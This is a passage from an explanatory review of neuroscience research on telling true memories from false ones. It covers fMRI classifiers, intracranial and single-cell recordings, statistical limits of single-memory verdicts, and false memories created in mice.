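True memories still produced more activity than false ones in several parts of the LOC. The two kinds of memory mostly activated different spots, and the only overlap measured 27 cubic millimetres, less than half the volume of one voxel in the scans. Activity there did not differ significantly between true and false memories, but the researchers had chosen that spot because both kinds activated it, which makes a similar response less surprising. In an earlier analysis, Karanian and Slotnick found that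 other parts of the LOC were more active when people correctly remembered a *scrambled* shape than when they did not, so LOC activity is not a simple sign of remembering an intact shape.

Karanian and Slotnick attribute the difference between motion and shape to how conscious the processing is. They propose that MT+ works largely outside awareness, while the LOC contributes to what a person consciously sees, so a conscious false memory is more likely to involve the LOC. Their own motion result fits this poorly, because MT+ was more active when students remembered motion than when they forgot it. Slotnick and Schacter had called their early visual signal nonconscious because it was just as strong for shapes that students failed to recognize. A difference between the tests might also matter, since a motionless shape on the screen may have discouraged students from picturing movement, while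 a plain disc left them free to picture any shape.

Their third study, which Fandakova and Dennis also cite, tested memory for location. People studied abstract shapes on the left or right and then saw them in the centre. When they confidently chose the wrong side, early visual areas became active, including the primary visual cortex. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers applied magnetic pulses through the skull between study and test, once a second for eight minutes, which usually makes the cortex underneath less excitable for a while. People had fewer confident false memories after pulses to the primary visual cortex than after pulses to the top of the head. This suggests that the primary visual cortex can help produce false memories, whereas a scan can only show that it is active during them. The same region was among those that best separated true recognition from false in Slotnick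 and Schacter's experiment.

### Markers outside the sensory areas

Researchers have also looked in the medial temporal lobe for a sign that a memory is true. In their 2001 experiment with videotaped speakers, Cabeza and colleagues found that the parahippocampal gyrus responded more strongly to studied words, which they interpreted as a sign that people were recovering sensory information. According to Karanian, three later experiments with pictures or imagined objects also found more activity in this region for true memories.

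Karanian and Slotnick then found the opposite when they treated movement as the context in which people had studied a shape. False memories of movement produced more parahippocampal activity than true ones, while true memories produced more hippocampal activity. They argue that the parahippocampal cortex handles context in general. A person who correctly remembers a moving shape may recall shape and movement together, but a person who wrongly remembers a still shape as moving has to supply the movement separately. In a further study, they found that true and false memories of context activated the region to a similar degree. Parahippocampal activity cannot serve as a general marker of truth if it can be higher, lower or the same for true memories depending on the task.

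Findings on the hippocampus have been just as inconsistent. It responded equally to true and false memories in Cabeza's experiment, but more to true memories in Karanian and Slotnick's. In work on memory for location, *The Anterior Prefrontal Cortex and the Hippocampus Are Negatively Correlated* (2017) starts from the observation that true and false memories activate overlapping parts of the hippocampus.

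In 2007 Hongkeun Kim and Cabeza proposed a marker that depends on confidence. Confident true memories went with activity in the medial temporal lobe, and confident false ones with activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas. Ghosh (2007), in *How “False” Memories Appear True*, attributes this difference to the medial temporal lobe retrieving specific facts about an episode and the frontoparietal network retrieving its gist. Such a marker would be useful because a person's stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and the marker could separate confident true memories from confident false ones. But the frontal and parietal cortex is also active when people remember correctly. Ye and Zhu both found that a high match there went with true memories as well as false ones. Karanian also cites an experiment by Elizabeth Chua and colleagues (2004), in which part of the left frontal lobe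 was active during confident memory judgments whether or not they were accurate.

### Where the studies agree

Experiments with one or two dozen people can easily disagree by chance, so Kyle Kurkela and Nancy Dennis combined many of them in a 2016 meta-analysis. Pavela and colleagues count 28 fMRI studies in it. The method, activation likelihood estimation, starts with the coordinates where each study reported activity. It spreads each point into a small cloud, to allow for imprecise locations, and tests whether clouds from different studies overlap more than they would by chance.

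Fandakova and Dennis report that false memories consistently activated the medial superior frontal gyrus, the left precentral gyrus and the left inferior parietal cortex. Later studies of younger and older adults found similar results. These areas help people search memory and check what they retrieve, which they do for true memories too. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020) quotes an earlier review that called the overlap between the brain networks for true and false memories a "ubiquitous" finding.

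In her meta-analysis, Dennis found that no single region of the medial temporal lobe was consistently involved in forming or retrieving false memories. Pavela and colleagues say the same analysis found reliable activity in the hippocampus on both sides, but Dennis's account is safer to follow because she carried out the analysis. Many individual studies have found medial temporal activity during false memories, so its absence from the combined result suggests that it depends on the task.

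The method is less informative about sensory activity because it detects places where studies agree. A false memory of a spoken word should involve different sensory areas from a false memory of a shape, so sensory activity could be common in false memories without appearing in the same areas across experiments. Zhu and colleagues, summarizing a meta-analysis, describe the results for the visual cortex as mixed, depending on the kind of material and on what researchers compared the false memories with.

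Pavela and colleagues instead measured cortical thickness in 61 people from two earlier experiments. People with a thicker right occipital pole, which includes primary visual cortex, were better at telling studied items from lures, while those with a thicker middle occipital gyrus, another visual area, were worse at it. These measurements describe lasting differences between people, so they cannot separate one person's true memories from their false ones.

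### How the brain judges an image real

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell perceived events from imagined ones. According to the source monitoring framework, vivid detail makes a remembered event seem perceived. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (2023) describes a second clue: imagined events tend to leave more traces of the mental effort that went into them.

Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, studied how people tell what they see from what they imagine while they are looking. The 26 participants looked for faint diagonal stripes that appeared in visual noise half the time. They also imagined stripes, tilted either the same way as the ones they were looking for or the opposite way, and rated how vivid the imagined stripes were. When the tilts matched and the imagined stripes were vivid, people were more likely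 to report seeing real stripes, even when there were none. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people also rated their imagery as more vivid when matching stripes were on the screen.

Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the temporal lobe, predicted whether people would judge the stripes real, regardless of whether they were. The researchers propose that this activity reflects the combined strength of what a person sees and what they imagine. If *P* is the signal from perception and *I* the signal from imagery, the person judges the stripes to be real when

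*P* + *I* > *θ*

where *θ* is a threshold. The anterior insula, deeper in the brain, seems to help apply it. Imagery usually produces a weaker signal than perception and stays below the threshold, but a vivid image can cross it when *P* is close to zero.

People's confidence may not reveal the mistake. The related paper *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Its first experiment, with 102 participants, measured how much evidence people needed before they reported a pattern. This criterion fell from 0.22 when they imagined nothing to 0.01 when they imagined the pattern they were looking for, so they reported it more readily.

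Dijkstra's 2025 experiment applies only indirectly to false memories because it tested perception, and participants answered while the screen was still in front of them. A person who mistakes a mental image for something real has a false belief about the event from the start, and any later memory of it may include the visual activity the image produced. The evidence was also correlational. Dijkstra told Scientific American that showing a causal role would require stimulating the fusiform gyrus to see whether things then seem more or less real.

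The activity she measured tracks what the person takes to be real, so it can be high even when the person is wrong. A strong sensory signal is therefore better evidence that someone is sincere in saying they saw something than that they saw it.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that no single feature of brain activity cleanly separates imagination from perception. To predict whether a couch will fit through a door, people must use what their visual system has learned about how objects look and move. A separate system for imagination would have to duplicate all that knowledge, which would be very wasteful, so the brain reuses the perceptual system. Brain scans and, more recently, single-cell recordings provide evidence of this reuse.

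Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea consider two clues the brain might still use to tell imagination from perception. The first is richness of detail, since imagined scenes often leave out details such as the colour of the couch. But people sometimes imagine such details anyway, and sometimes need to. The second is deliberate control, which imagining usually requires. But images also come to mind unbidden, and people exert similar control over perception when they pay attention. The researchers conclude that the brain must weigh several imperfect clues and adjust to the situation. Someone trying to make the distinction from a brain scan has to rely on similar clues.

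### The version of the hypothesis that survives

False memories also involve sensory activity, so the sensory reactivation hypothesis is wrong in its simplest form. A more limited version still holds. On average, a true memory restores more of the specific activity that the original event produced, especially in brain areas that processed details missing from the false memory's source.

The best evidence for this version comes from measuring how closely brain activity during remembering matches activity during the original experience. Two memories can activate the visual cortex equally strongly even if only one reproduces the original pattern. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that this match is greater for true memories than for false ones in visual areas at the back of the brain, including the lingual gyrus. Shao and colleagues' finding that no region restored the original event more strongly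 for false memories is consistent with this. In the Carpenter experiment, however, unseen objects that fitted a scene also produced visual activity resembling that for studied objects, so a match with the general kind of thing a person saw is not enough to show that a memory is true.

The direction of an average difference may even depend on which people are scanned. Fandakova and Dennis describe a study by Krystal Leger and colleagues (2024), who showed Americans and Taiwanese people pictures of objects and similar-looking lures. More activity in the left fusiform gyrus was associated with better memory performance among the Americans but worse among the Taiwanese.

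The surviving version of the claim also holds only if the person learned the true and false details in different ways. If the news report had shown the passer-by a doctored photograph of the junction with a yield sign, instead of only mentioning the sign, remembering it could bring back visual activity from a picture the passer-by had actually seen.

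## How well one memory can be judged

The evidence for the sensory reactivation hypothesis consists of differences between averages. A court needs to know whether one disputed memory is true, and a clear average difference may be of little help with that, as in the earlier example of a made-up brain region with an AUC of 0.64.

Collecting more data does not solve this problem, because it makes the averages more precise without reducing the overlap between single responses. With 2,000 trials of each kind, researchers could be confident of a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, but the AUC would be only 0.53, barely better than chance.

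Bernstein and Loftus (2009), in *How to Tell If a Particular Memory Is True or False*, knew of no brain measurement that could predict whether a single memory was true. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience*, tested how much a classifier could infer from the brain's response to one item.

### Four hundred faces

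Sixteen adults aged 18 to 27 studied 210 photographs of faces for four seconds each and tried to memorize them. About an hour later they lay in a scanner and saw 400 faces, half of them studied and half new. Each face appeared for two seconds, followed by an eight-second pause. Participants pressed one of five buttons to say that they

- recollected studying the face, meaning that some detail of the earlier occasion came back to them
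- were highly confident that they had studied it
- thought they had studied it, with low confidence
- thought it was new, with low confidence
- were highly confident that it was new.

They recognized 70% of the studied faces and correctly rejected 71% of the new ones.

The researchers averaged the signal from four to eight seconds after each face appeared, when the blood response peaks. This gave them one pattern of activity across 23,000 voxels for each face. They left out the areas that control movement so the classifier could not simply detect which finger a participant had used.

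Their classifier used logistic regression, which gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted activity, and converts the total into a probability that the pattern belongs to one category rather than another. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of a participant's trials, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every trial. They used equal numbers of trials from the two categories, because a classifier can otherwise score well by always choosing the more common one.

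### Felt oldness and real oldness

The design let the researchers separate a face's subjective status (whether it felt old) from its objective status (whether it was old). They could compare faces that differed in both respects, or hold one constant and vary the other. In the table, a miss is a studied face that the participant called new, and a correct rejection is an unstudied face that the participant called new.

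| Comparison | What differs | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and correct rejections | Felt and real status | 0.83 |
| Hits and misses | Felt status only (all faces old) | 0.75 |
| False alarms and correct rejections | Felt status only (all faces new) | 0.70 |
| Low-confidence hits and false alarms | Real status only (all called old) | 0.59 |
| Low-confidence misses and correct rejections | Real status only (all called new) | 0.51 |

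The AUC of 0.83 is high, but it doesn't show what the classifier detected, because the faces participants felt they had seen before were also the ones they had seen. Comparing false alarms with correct rejections is more informative because participants had seen none of these faces before, so the classifier couldn't have used a trace of an earlier viewing. It must have relied on activity that accompanied the experience of recognition or the decision to report it.

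Some of that activity may have reflected confidence, because most misses were hesitant answers and most hits were recollected or confident ones. When Rissman and colleagues used only low-confidence answers, the AUCs for felt status fell to 0.67 for studied faces and 0.66 for new ones. These figures are a fairer comparison with the 0.59 and 0.51 for real status, and they leave a smaller gap between felt and real status.

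The classifier could also distinguish between different experiences of remembering, separating recollected hits from low-confidence hits with an AUC of 0.90 and from confident hits with an AUC of 0.79. Activity in the left frontal lobe and both parietal lobes made it more likely to label a face "old", whether or not the face was old. This fits the earlier finding that true and false memories share a network of frontal and parietal areas.

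Fine detail in the scans contributed little. When the researchers replaced the 23,000 voxels with the average activity of 80 large regions, the AUC for hits and correct rejections fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. The classifier was probably detecting brain activity involved in remembering and deciding generally, rather than a trace of any particular face.

### True against false recognition

The AUC of 0.59 for low-confidence hits and false alarms is the study's only evidence that a single scan can help distinguish true recognition from false. If the classifier were only guessing, a result this far above 0.5 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. This low probability is strong evidence that the classifier does better than guessing, but it doesn't measure how much better.

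The result also provides no evidence about convincing false memories. The researchers excluded participants who had fewer than 18 trials in either category, and confident errors were too rare to meet this minimum. On average, a participant falsely claimed to recollect 2.3 new faces and was highly confident of having seen another 11.2. The researchers also had not chosen the new faces as lures that resembled particular studied faces. Most of the errors were therefore hesitant, unlike a witness's firm memory of a yield sign.

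Even for low-confidence mistakes, the classifier may have detected a difference in how familiar the faces felt. "Low confidence" covers anything from a near guess to a fairly strong hunch, and the studied faces probably felt slightly more familiar on average than the new ones. Rissman and colleagues raise this possibility because the classifier could not separate old from new among faces that participants had called new. If it had been detecting a record of past experience that does not depend on awareness, it should have had some success with those faces too. Slotnick and Schacter did find such a record for missed shapes, but only in averages.

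A search through small patches of the brain offers some support for sensory reactivation. One of the two most successful patches was in the right fusiform cortex, which helps process faces. Its AUC was only 0.57, and even that is probably too high, because the researchers chose the patch from thousands after seeing the results.

The result also did not generalize convincingly from one person to another. For most comparisons, a classifier trained on fifteen participants worked about as well on the sixteenth as one trained on that person's own scans. But for low-confidence hits and false alarms, performance was no longer reliably above chance (p = 0.1). The drop was not statistically significant, so a signal shared across people may exist. Investigators would need such a signal because they rarely have dozens of a witness's memories already known to be true or false on which to train a classifier.

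Later descriptions can make these results sound stronger than they are. In *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, Rissman and Murphy (2024) report the 0.83 as an accuracy of 83% and say that the classifier told true from false recognition 59% of the time. Both figures are AUCs, which describe choices between pairs of faces, but an investigator judging a single memory has no pair to compare. When the classifier labeled each face separately, it was right for 76% of hits and correct rejections. It reached 95% only on the trials where its probabilities were most extreme.

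### When nobody asks about memory

Participants in the main experiment tried to decide whether they had seen each face. In a second experiment, seven new participants rated faces for attractiveness, with no warning of a memory test. During the first half of the scan, they judged only whether each face was male or female. They then made the same memory judgments as the first group.

When participants judged whether they remembered each face, the classifier separated old faces from new ones with an AUC of 0.71, ignoring their answers. When they judged each face's sex, the AUC was 0.56, which was not reliably above chance. A classifier trained on one task and tested on the other did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51.

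The brain had nevertheless responded to the repetition. During the male-or-female task, studied faces produced less activity on average than new ones in several areas, including the right fusiform cortex. Such reductions are a common sign of priming. The signal was evidently too weak and variable to identify single faces, although the group had only seven people and the researchers used a lenient threshold to find the average difference.

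In Rissman's experiment, the classifier worked well only when the person was deliberately trying to remember, and it then mostly detected what they had concluded. This limits what investigators could do with a nonconscious signal like the one Slotnick and Schacter found.

### What a verdict is worth

A short calculation shows what an AUC of 0.59 would mean for one memory. As in the earlier made-up example, assume that readings for true and false memories follow normal distributions of equal width, with averages *d′* standard deviations apart. Then

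AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.59 gives a *d′* of about 0.32. If true and false memories are equally common, the best rule is to call a memory true when its reading falls above the midpoint between the two averages. The proportion of correct verdicts is then

Φ(*d′*/2) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56

or 56%, against 50% for guessing. The assumption of normal distributions seems reasonable here, because the same formulas turn the AUC of 0.83 into an accuracy of 75%, close to the 76% that the researchers measured.

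True and false memories are not usually equally common. Suppose that 80% of the memories are true, which is also how often Rissman's participants were right when they said they were highly confident that a face was old. The classifier would then sort 1,000 memories as follows.

| Verdict | Really true | Really false | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 451 | 87 | 84% |
| "False" | 349 | 113 | 76% |

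A "true" label raises the probability that a memory is true from 80% to about 84%, and a "false" label lowers it to about 76%, so most memories labeled false are actually true. Someone who believed every memory would be right 80% of the time, compared with only 56% for someone who followed the classifier.

Relying only on extreme readings would not help much. A reading *x* standard deviations above the midpoint multiplies the odds that the memory is true by e^(*d′x*), and a reading the same distance below divides them by that amount. If the odds that the memory is true start at four to one, a reading would have to fall about 4.3 standard deviations below the midpoint before the memory was more likely false than true. Under these assumptions, roughly one false memory in 60,000 would produce a reading that low.

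Combining readings would help if they were independent, since the separation between the averages grows with the square root of their number. To reach 95% accuracy with equal numbers of true and false memories, an investigator would need

*n* = (2 × 1.645 / 0.32)² ≈ 104

using the unrounded value of *d′*. One memory cannot supply 104 independent readings. After the first showing, a new face is no longer new, and the person may remember their previous answer. Some of the scatter also belongs to the memory itself. If a true memory happens to be faint, it will tend to give a low reading every time, and averaging will only measure that faintness more precisely. An investigator could take one reading from each of 104 different memories, but would then learn whether the batch was true, provided that all of it was true or all of it was false.

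In this experiment, asking participants how well they remembered was more useful. Half the faces were old, so participants' response rates imply that about 94% of "recollected" answers were correct, compared with 80% of highly confident "old" answers and 56% of hesitant ones. Such reports would be less helpful with lures, since Slotnick and Schacter's students were almost as sure about related shapes as about studied ones.

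### Photographs from daily life

Memories of richer experiences than seeing a face on a laptop screen might leave clearer evidence. To test this, Rissman, Chow and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding fMRI Signatures of Real-world Autobiographical Memory Retrieval*, gave 16 students necklace cameras that took photographs automatically for three weeks. The cameras had no screens, so the students could not look at the pictures. About a week after returning the cameras, they viewed 300 sequences of four photographs in a scanner, 180 from their own lives and 120 from other students' lives. They judged whose life each sequence came from and how well they remembered the event.

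The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.92 in separating events that students correctly recognized as their own from events they correctly attributed to someone else. It did about equally well for events from each of the three weeks. A classifier trained on the earlier face experiment also had some success with these events (AUC 0.75), even though the participants, scanner and type of picture were different. Recognition therefore seems to produce a fairly general pattern of activity. Rissman and Murphy again describe the main result as an accuracy of 91%, but by the conversion above, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to about 84% correct for single events.

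The study could not test false memories because the students made too few errors. Excluding the sequences they were unsure about, they claimed only 13% of other people's events as their own. The researchers used only correct answers, so every event that felt like the student's own really was. The 0.92 can therefore be compared with the 0.83 for faces, but not with the 0.59.

Another camera study came closer to the situation of someone who has seen pictures of an event but was not there. For *Multi-voxel pattern classification differentiates personally experienced event memories from secondhand event knowledge* (Chow, Westphal and Rissman, 2018), 18 students wore cameras for three weeks. A week later they previewed half of the photograph sequences from their own lives and half of those from another student's. The next day, in the scanner, they saw all the sequences and judged whose life each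 one showed.

The researchers trained classifiers on two sets of brain regions from an earlier meta-analysis. One set, which includes the medial temporal lobes and the medial prefrontal cortex, is active when people recall their own lives. The other, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, is active when people recognize material they studied in a laboratory.

The most relevant comparison was between events that students had lived through but never seen in photographs and other people's events that they had seen only in photographs. The autobiographical regions separated these with an AUC of 0.82, and the laboratory regions with an AUC of 0.77. The laboratory regions detected whether a student had previewed a sequence with an AUC of only 0.59, and the autobiographical regions could not detect this reliably.

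This shows that living through an event and seeing pictures of it can produce distinguishable brain activity, at least when the person knows which is which. Chow and colleagues again analysed only correct answers. Students gave the right answer for 88% of the other person's events, which left at most about 14 errors each. The classifier may have detected the students' judgment that an event came from their own lives, rather than whether it actually did. To separate the two, researchers would need students who had come to believe that someone else's photographs showed their own past.

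### Other possible signals

Films also let researchers study richer memories while keeping a record of what people saw. In an experiment by Avi Mendelsohn and colleagues (2010), which Rissman and Murphy review, people watched a documentary and, a week later, judged statements about it in a scanner. For accurate statements, activity in the left medial temporal lobe was more closely coordinated with activity in temporal and parietal areas when people answered correctly than when they answered wrongly.

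This coordination was about the same whether people wrongly accepted invented statements or correctly rejected them. A low level of coordination therefore could not show that someone had accepted an invented statement.

Other researchers have looked for brain regions whose activity varies with a memory's accuracy rather than with how it feels. In *Sensitivity of the hippocampus to objective but not subjective episodic memory judgments*, Thakral, Yu and Rugg reanalysed scans of 18 young adults who had studied pictures on the left or right of a screen. At test, participants said whether they remembered some detail of seeing each picture or only knew they had seen it, then chose the side where it had appeared.

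The informative cases were those where the feeling of remembering did not match accuracy. The hippocampus was more active when people said they merely knew a picture but chose the correct side than when they claimed to remember it but chose the wrong side. The left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that activity in the hippocampus reflects whether someone has recovered the correct context, while activity in the angular gyrus reflects the experience of remembering.

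These were again group averages, some of them based on few trials. A typical participant contributed only about 13 pictures that they merely knew and placed on the wrong side. Correct answers could also reflect luck. People chose the correct side for 68% of the pictures they merely knew, and if they guessed whenever they did not know the side, nearly half of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The hippocampus also responds to false memories in some tasks, so a strong response there would not prove that a particular memory was true.

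*Distinct neural mechanisms underlie subjective and objective recollection* separated how vivid a memory felt from how accurate it was by varying the wrong answers in a memory test. Participants studied pictures of objects and later had to pick the studied picture from a pair. Sometimes the wrong picture resembled the right one, and sometimes it resembled a different object they had studied. People chose correctly more often when the two pictures resembled each other, probably because they had to look for a specific distinguishing detail. But they claimed a vivid memory more often when the two pictures were unlike each other, and this difference was larger when they chose wrongly.

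Part of the upper parietal lobe was more active in the condition that produced more accurate choices, and it was equally active whether or not people reported a vivid memory. The precuneus and neighbouring areas were more active in the condition that produced more vivid memories, and also when people reported one. Participants then decided which answers should count towards their final score. They were more willing to count answers from the condition in which they felt surer but were less accurate, so their feelings of remembering influenced their decisions.

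Marini, Agosta and colleagues (2012), in *True and False DRM Memories*, also looked for a difference between true and false memories, but used reaction times instead of a scanner. Their 36 students heard eight lists of related words. The students said they had heard 90% of the studied words they were tested on, and 84% of the theme words, which were related to the lists but not on them. They then sorted sentences by pressing one of two keys. Some sentences were plainly true or false, such as "I am in front of a computer", and others claimed that the student had heard a particular word.

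The test assumes that people respond faster when one key covers two things they associate. If a student associates "I heard the word *butter*" with truth, they should sort it faster when it shares a key with true sentences. Marini and colleagues found that students associated studied words with truth more strongly than they did theme words, although they had accepted both as old.

This may reflect a difference in how sure the students were, because the memory test recorded only whether they thought they had heard a word. The comparison was also between averages rather than individual memories. The researchers mention an accuracy of about 91% for this type of test, but that figure is for identifying which of two events in someone's life really happened, not for telling a true memory from a false one that the person believes.

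### Evidence outside the brain

Investigators can also examine the person reporting the memory, or what the report says. Bernstein and Loftus discuss both approaches using the example of a woman who testifies that her grandfather abused her and that she recovered the memory in therapy many years later. They unfortunately describe a sincere error as an unintentional kind of lie.

Questionnaires can measure traits such as suggestibility and vivid imagination. Some studies have found that people with high scores are more prone to false memories, but others have failed to replicate this. Even a reliable correlation, like an average difference in brain activity, would not show whether a particular memory is true, since suggestible people have many true memories and less suggestible people have some false ones.

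Investigators can judge the content of a report by scoring it against 19 criteria, such as logical structure, unusual details and spontaneous corrections. A review of 37 studies found that the amount of detail best separated true statements from false ones, but the differences in controlled experiments were fairly small. Suggestion and repeated imagining can also add detail, so a richly detailed report may come from a true memory or a well-rehearsed false one.

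Bernstein and Loftus conclude that it may be virtually impossible to tell reliably whether a particular memory is true without independent corroboration. Their example of corroboration is a medical report from the time of the alleged abuse. For the passer-by who remembers a yield sign, it could be a dated photograph of the junction or the highway authority's record of which sign stood there.

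## What better measurement could recover

The classifier used to separate true from false recognition of faces reached an AUC of only 0.59. The scanner may have blurred a real difference in the brain, in which case a better instrument would help. Or there may have been little difference in the brain to detect.

### Limits of the instrument and limits of memory

In *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020), the legal scholar Emily Murphy and Jesse Rissman distinguish between technological and biological limits on detecting memories from brain data. Better tools can remove a technological limit, but a biological limit comes from how memory works and would remain with any tool. They warn that a better method may still overcome a limit that looks biological today.

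Biology limits what a test can find. People form no lasting memory of much of what they ignore, and other memories fade beyond detection. This fading is hard to study because testing a memory can strengthen it. If a researcher tests someone's memory in January and again in June, the first test may prevent the forgetting that the second was meant to measure.

Murphy and Rissman suspect that biology also limits how well sincerely believed false memories can be detected. Classifiers had improved greatly by 2020, but they still could not reliably tell a believed false memory from a true one. In one experiment, they also failed to distinguish people who had carried out a mock theft from people who had only planned it or read about it. Psychologists would expect such failures if the same process of reconstruction produces both true and false memories. Murphy and Rissman state their conclusion conditionally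 and accept that later technology might reveal a clear difference.

A weakness in their argument is that much of this progress was in analysis rather than measurement. A classifier can use only what the scanner recorded, so if true and false memories differ in which cells fire within a voxel, that difference may be lost before the analysis begins. The camera studies, which used the richest memories, also included too few errors to test the point.

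### Electrodes in the hippocampus

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. These electrodes measure electrical activity directly, rather than the slower blood response that follows it. In *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories*, Herz, Bukala and colleagues (2023) used them to compare brain activity in the moments before true and false recall.

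Patients saw 12 or 15 unrelated words, did arithmetic for 20 seconds, and then had 30 seconds to say every word they remembered from that list. They sometimes said words from earlier lists or words that had not been on any list. The main analysis covered 101 patients with electrodes in the hippocampus. A second experiment, with 54 such patients, used lists drawn from categories such as flowers and insects.

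The researchers analysed half a second of brain activity just before each recalled word. Fast activity, at 44 to 100 cycles per second, was stronger before correct recalls than before false ones in both experiments. The difference appeared about 650 milliseconds before the patient spoke and was gone by the time they began, so it seems to reflect retrieval itself rather than a longer spell of tiredness or inattention.

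Slower activity, at 6 to 18 cycles per second, tends to fall when people remember something. When the lists contained unrelated words, it fell less before patients recalled words that had been on no list than before they recalled correct ones. It fell about as much before words from an earlier list as before correct ones, although a further analysis that isolated rhythmic activity found a small difference. Patients had studied those earlier words and were wrong only about which list they came from. Herz and colleagues conclude that the slow signal reflects how closely a word's context matches the one the patient is trying to recall. A false memory from a similar context can match almost as well as a true one.

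The average difference in fast activity was about six standard errors in each experiment, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Classifying single recalls was much harder. The team trained classifiers on signals from all of a patient's electrodes, inside and outside the hippocampus, to distinguish one kind of recall from the others. In new sessions, the AUCs were 0.53 to 0.55 for unrelated words and 0.54 to 0.62 for categorized ones. By the earlier conversion, the highest of these, 0.62, means about 59% correct when the two kinds are equally common. The classifiers beat chance in 21% of individual patients with unrelated words and 32% with categorized ones, compared with the roughly 5% expected by luck.

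Recording from inside the skull therefore did not clearly improve on the scanner's 0.59, but this is weak evidence of a biological limit. Doctors had chosen the electrode sites for medical reasons, each electrode combined signals from many cells, and a typical patient in the main analysis supplied only 33 correct recalls and 24 false ones. The researchers expect better results from tasks designed to produce false memories.

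The patients also did not rate their confidence, so some false recalls may have been guesses. The researchers controlled for how late each word was recalled, because people tend to be less sure of later words, and the differences in the hippocampus remained. But a word's position is only a rough guide to how sure someone is. Fandakova and Dennis cite the study as an example of a finding that may be specific to its situation, and call for more replication in this field.

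### Recording single cells

Finer wires can record individual nerve cells. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues, 2022) describes 34 epilepsy patients who judged whether each word in a long series was new or repeated. In the hippocampus and three other regions, 8% to 14% of cells fired differently for repeated words in general than for new ones.

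The hippocampus alone also showed a signal for particular words. It appeared in only about 0.25% of the recordings, each of one cell's response to one word. The cells that showed it responded strongly to fewer than two repeated words each, on average. Averaging activity across a voxel would hide a signal this sparse, and looking only for cells that respond to repetition in general would miss it. Urgolites and colleagues found it by comparing the most extreme responses to new and repeated words.

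Unlike that experiment, *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026) used lures. The researchers recorded 3,506 cells in 97 patients who were trying to recognize images. Some cells responded differently to studied images that patients recognized than to lures that they falsely recognized. The responses of other cells varied with the patient's choice. Taken together, cells in the hippocampus predicted whether the patient had actually studied an image, while cells in the pre-supplementary motor area, a frontal region that helps prepare actions, predicted what the patient would decide.

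This is the best evidence so far that some of the difficulty comes from the measuring instrument. Although the patients accepted the lures, their hippocampal cells still carried information about which images were old. But a prediction that works across many images can be wrong about a particular one. The patients were also looking at the images, so their brains could compare each one with what they had stored, while a witness recalling a junction has only the stored record.

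Scalp recordings in *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* (2024) give some support to both sides. Researchers trained a classifier to separate new objects that people wrongly found familiar from ones that they correctly rejected. The same classifier could then separate faces that people knew from strangers' faces, so true and false familiarity share some brain activity. But a classifier trained to separate forgotten objects from new ones could also separate the faces, so the brain had apparently kept some record of objects that people had seen but called new.

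### A false memory made with light

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They used genetically modified mice and a virus to label active cells with a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked the labeling, so the researchers could choose when to start it by removing the drug.

The mice first explored box A while the researchers labeled active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The next day, the mice received foot shocks in box B while light reactivated the cells labeled in box A. When they returned to box A, they froze, a sign of fear, more than they had before the shocks and more than control mice whose labeled cells did not respond to light. They showed no extra freezing in a third box. In a separate experiment with two connected chambers, mice avoided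 the chamber whose labeled cells the researchers had reactivated during the shocks.

The false memory also affected the amygdala, which is involved in fear. Returning to box A, or to box B, where the shocks had really happened, activated more amygdala cells than visiting a neutral box did. In MIT News' *Neuroscientists plant false memories in the brain*, senior researcher Susumu Tonegawa says that the brain recalls false and genuine memories by the same mechanism.

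The same mechanism can still produce different patterns of activity. The researchers counted active cells in two parts of the amygdala, and similar counts could come from different cells. The false memory was also weaker than one from ordinary fear training. And the method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where different boxes activated more of the same cells (about 30% overlap, compared with 1% in the dentate gyrus).

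The experiment nevertheless suggests why a false memory could be very hard to detect. Each mouse had a real record of box A and a real record of being shocked, and only the link between them was false. To detect the error, someone examining the mouse's brain would need a sign that the mouse was not in box A when the link formed. Nobody knows whether the brain keeps such a sign.

### When recall changes a memory

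Ramirez and colleagues suggest that some human false memories form in a similar way, when a person recalls one thing during an emotionally powerful event. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable until the brain stabilizes it again, and new information can enter the memory during this period.

*Controlling unwanted memories* (2025) describes an experiment by Almut Hupbach and colleagues in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. The researchers reminded some of them of the first set before they learned the second. Two days after that, those who had been reminded mixed objects from the second set into their recall of the first.

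Better brain measurement can recover an original memory only if the record of it survives. Reconsolidation theory implies that the brain alters that record. *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation* (2025) describes a rival view, in which recall creates a new record that interferes with the old one. In that case, a good enough instrument might still find the original, even if the person can't recall it. Researchers have a similar dispute about how animals lose a fear. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) cites some studies in which the brain reverses the changes that stored the fear, and others in which it adds a second memory that suppresses the first.

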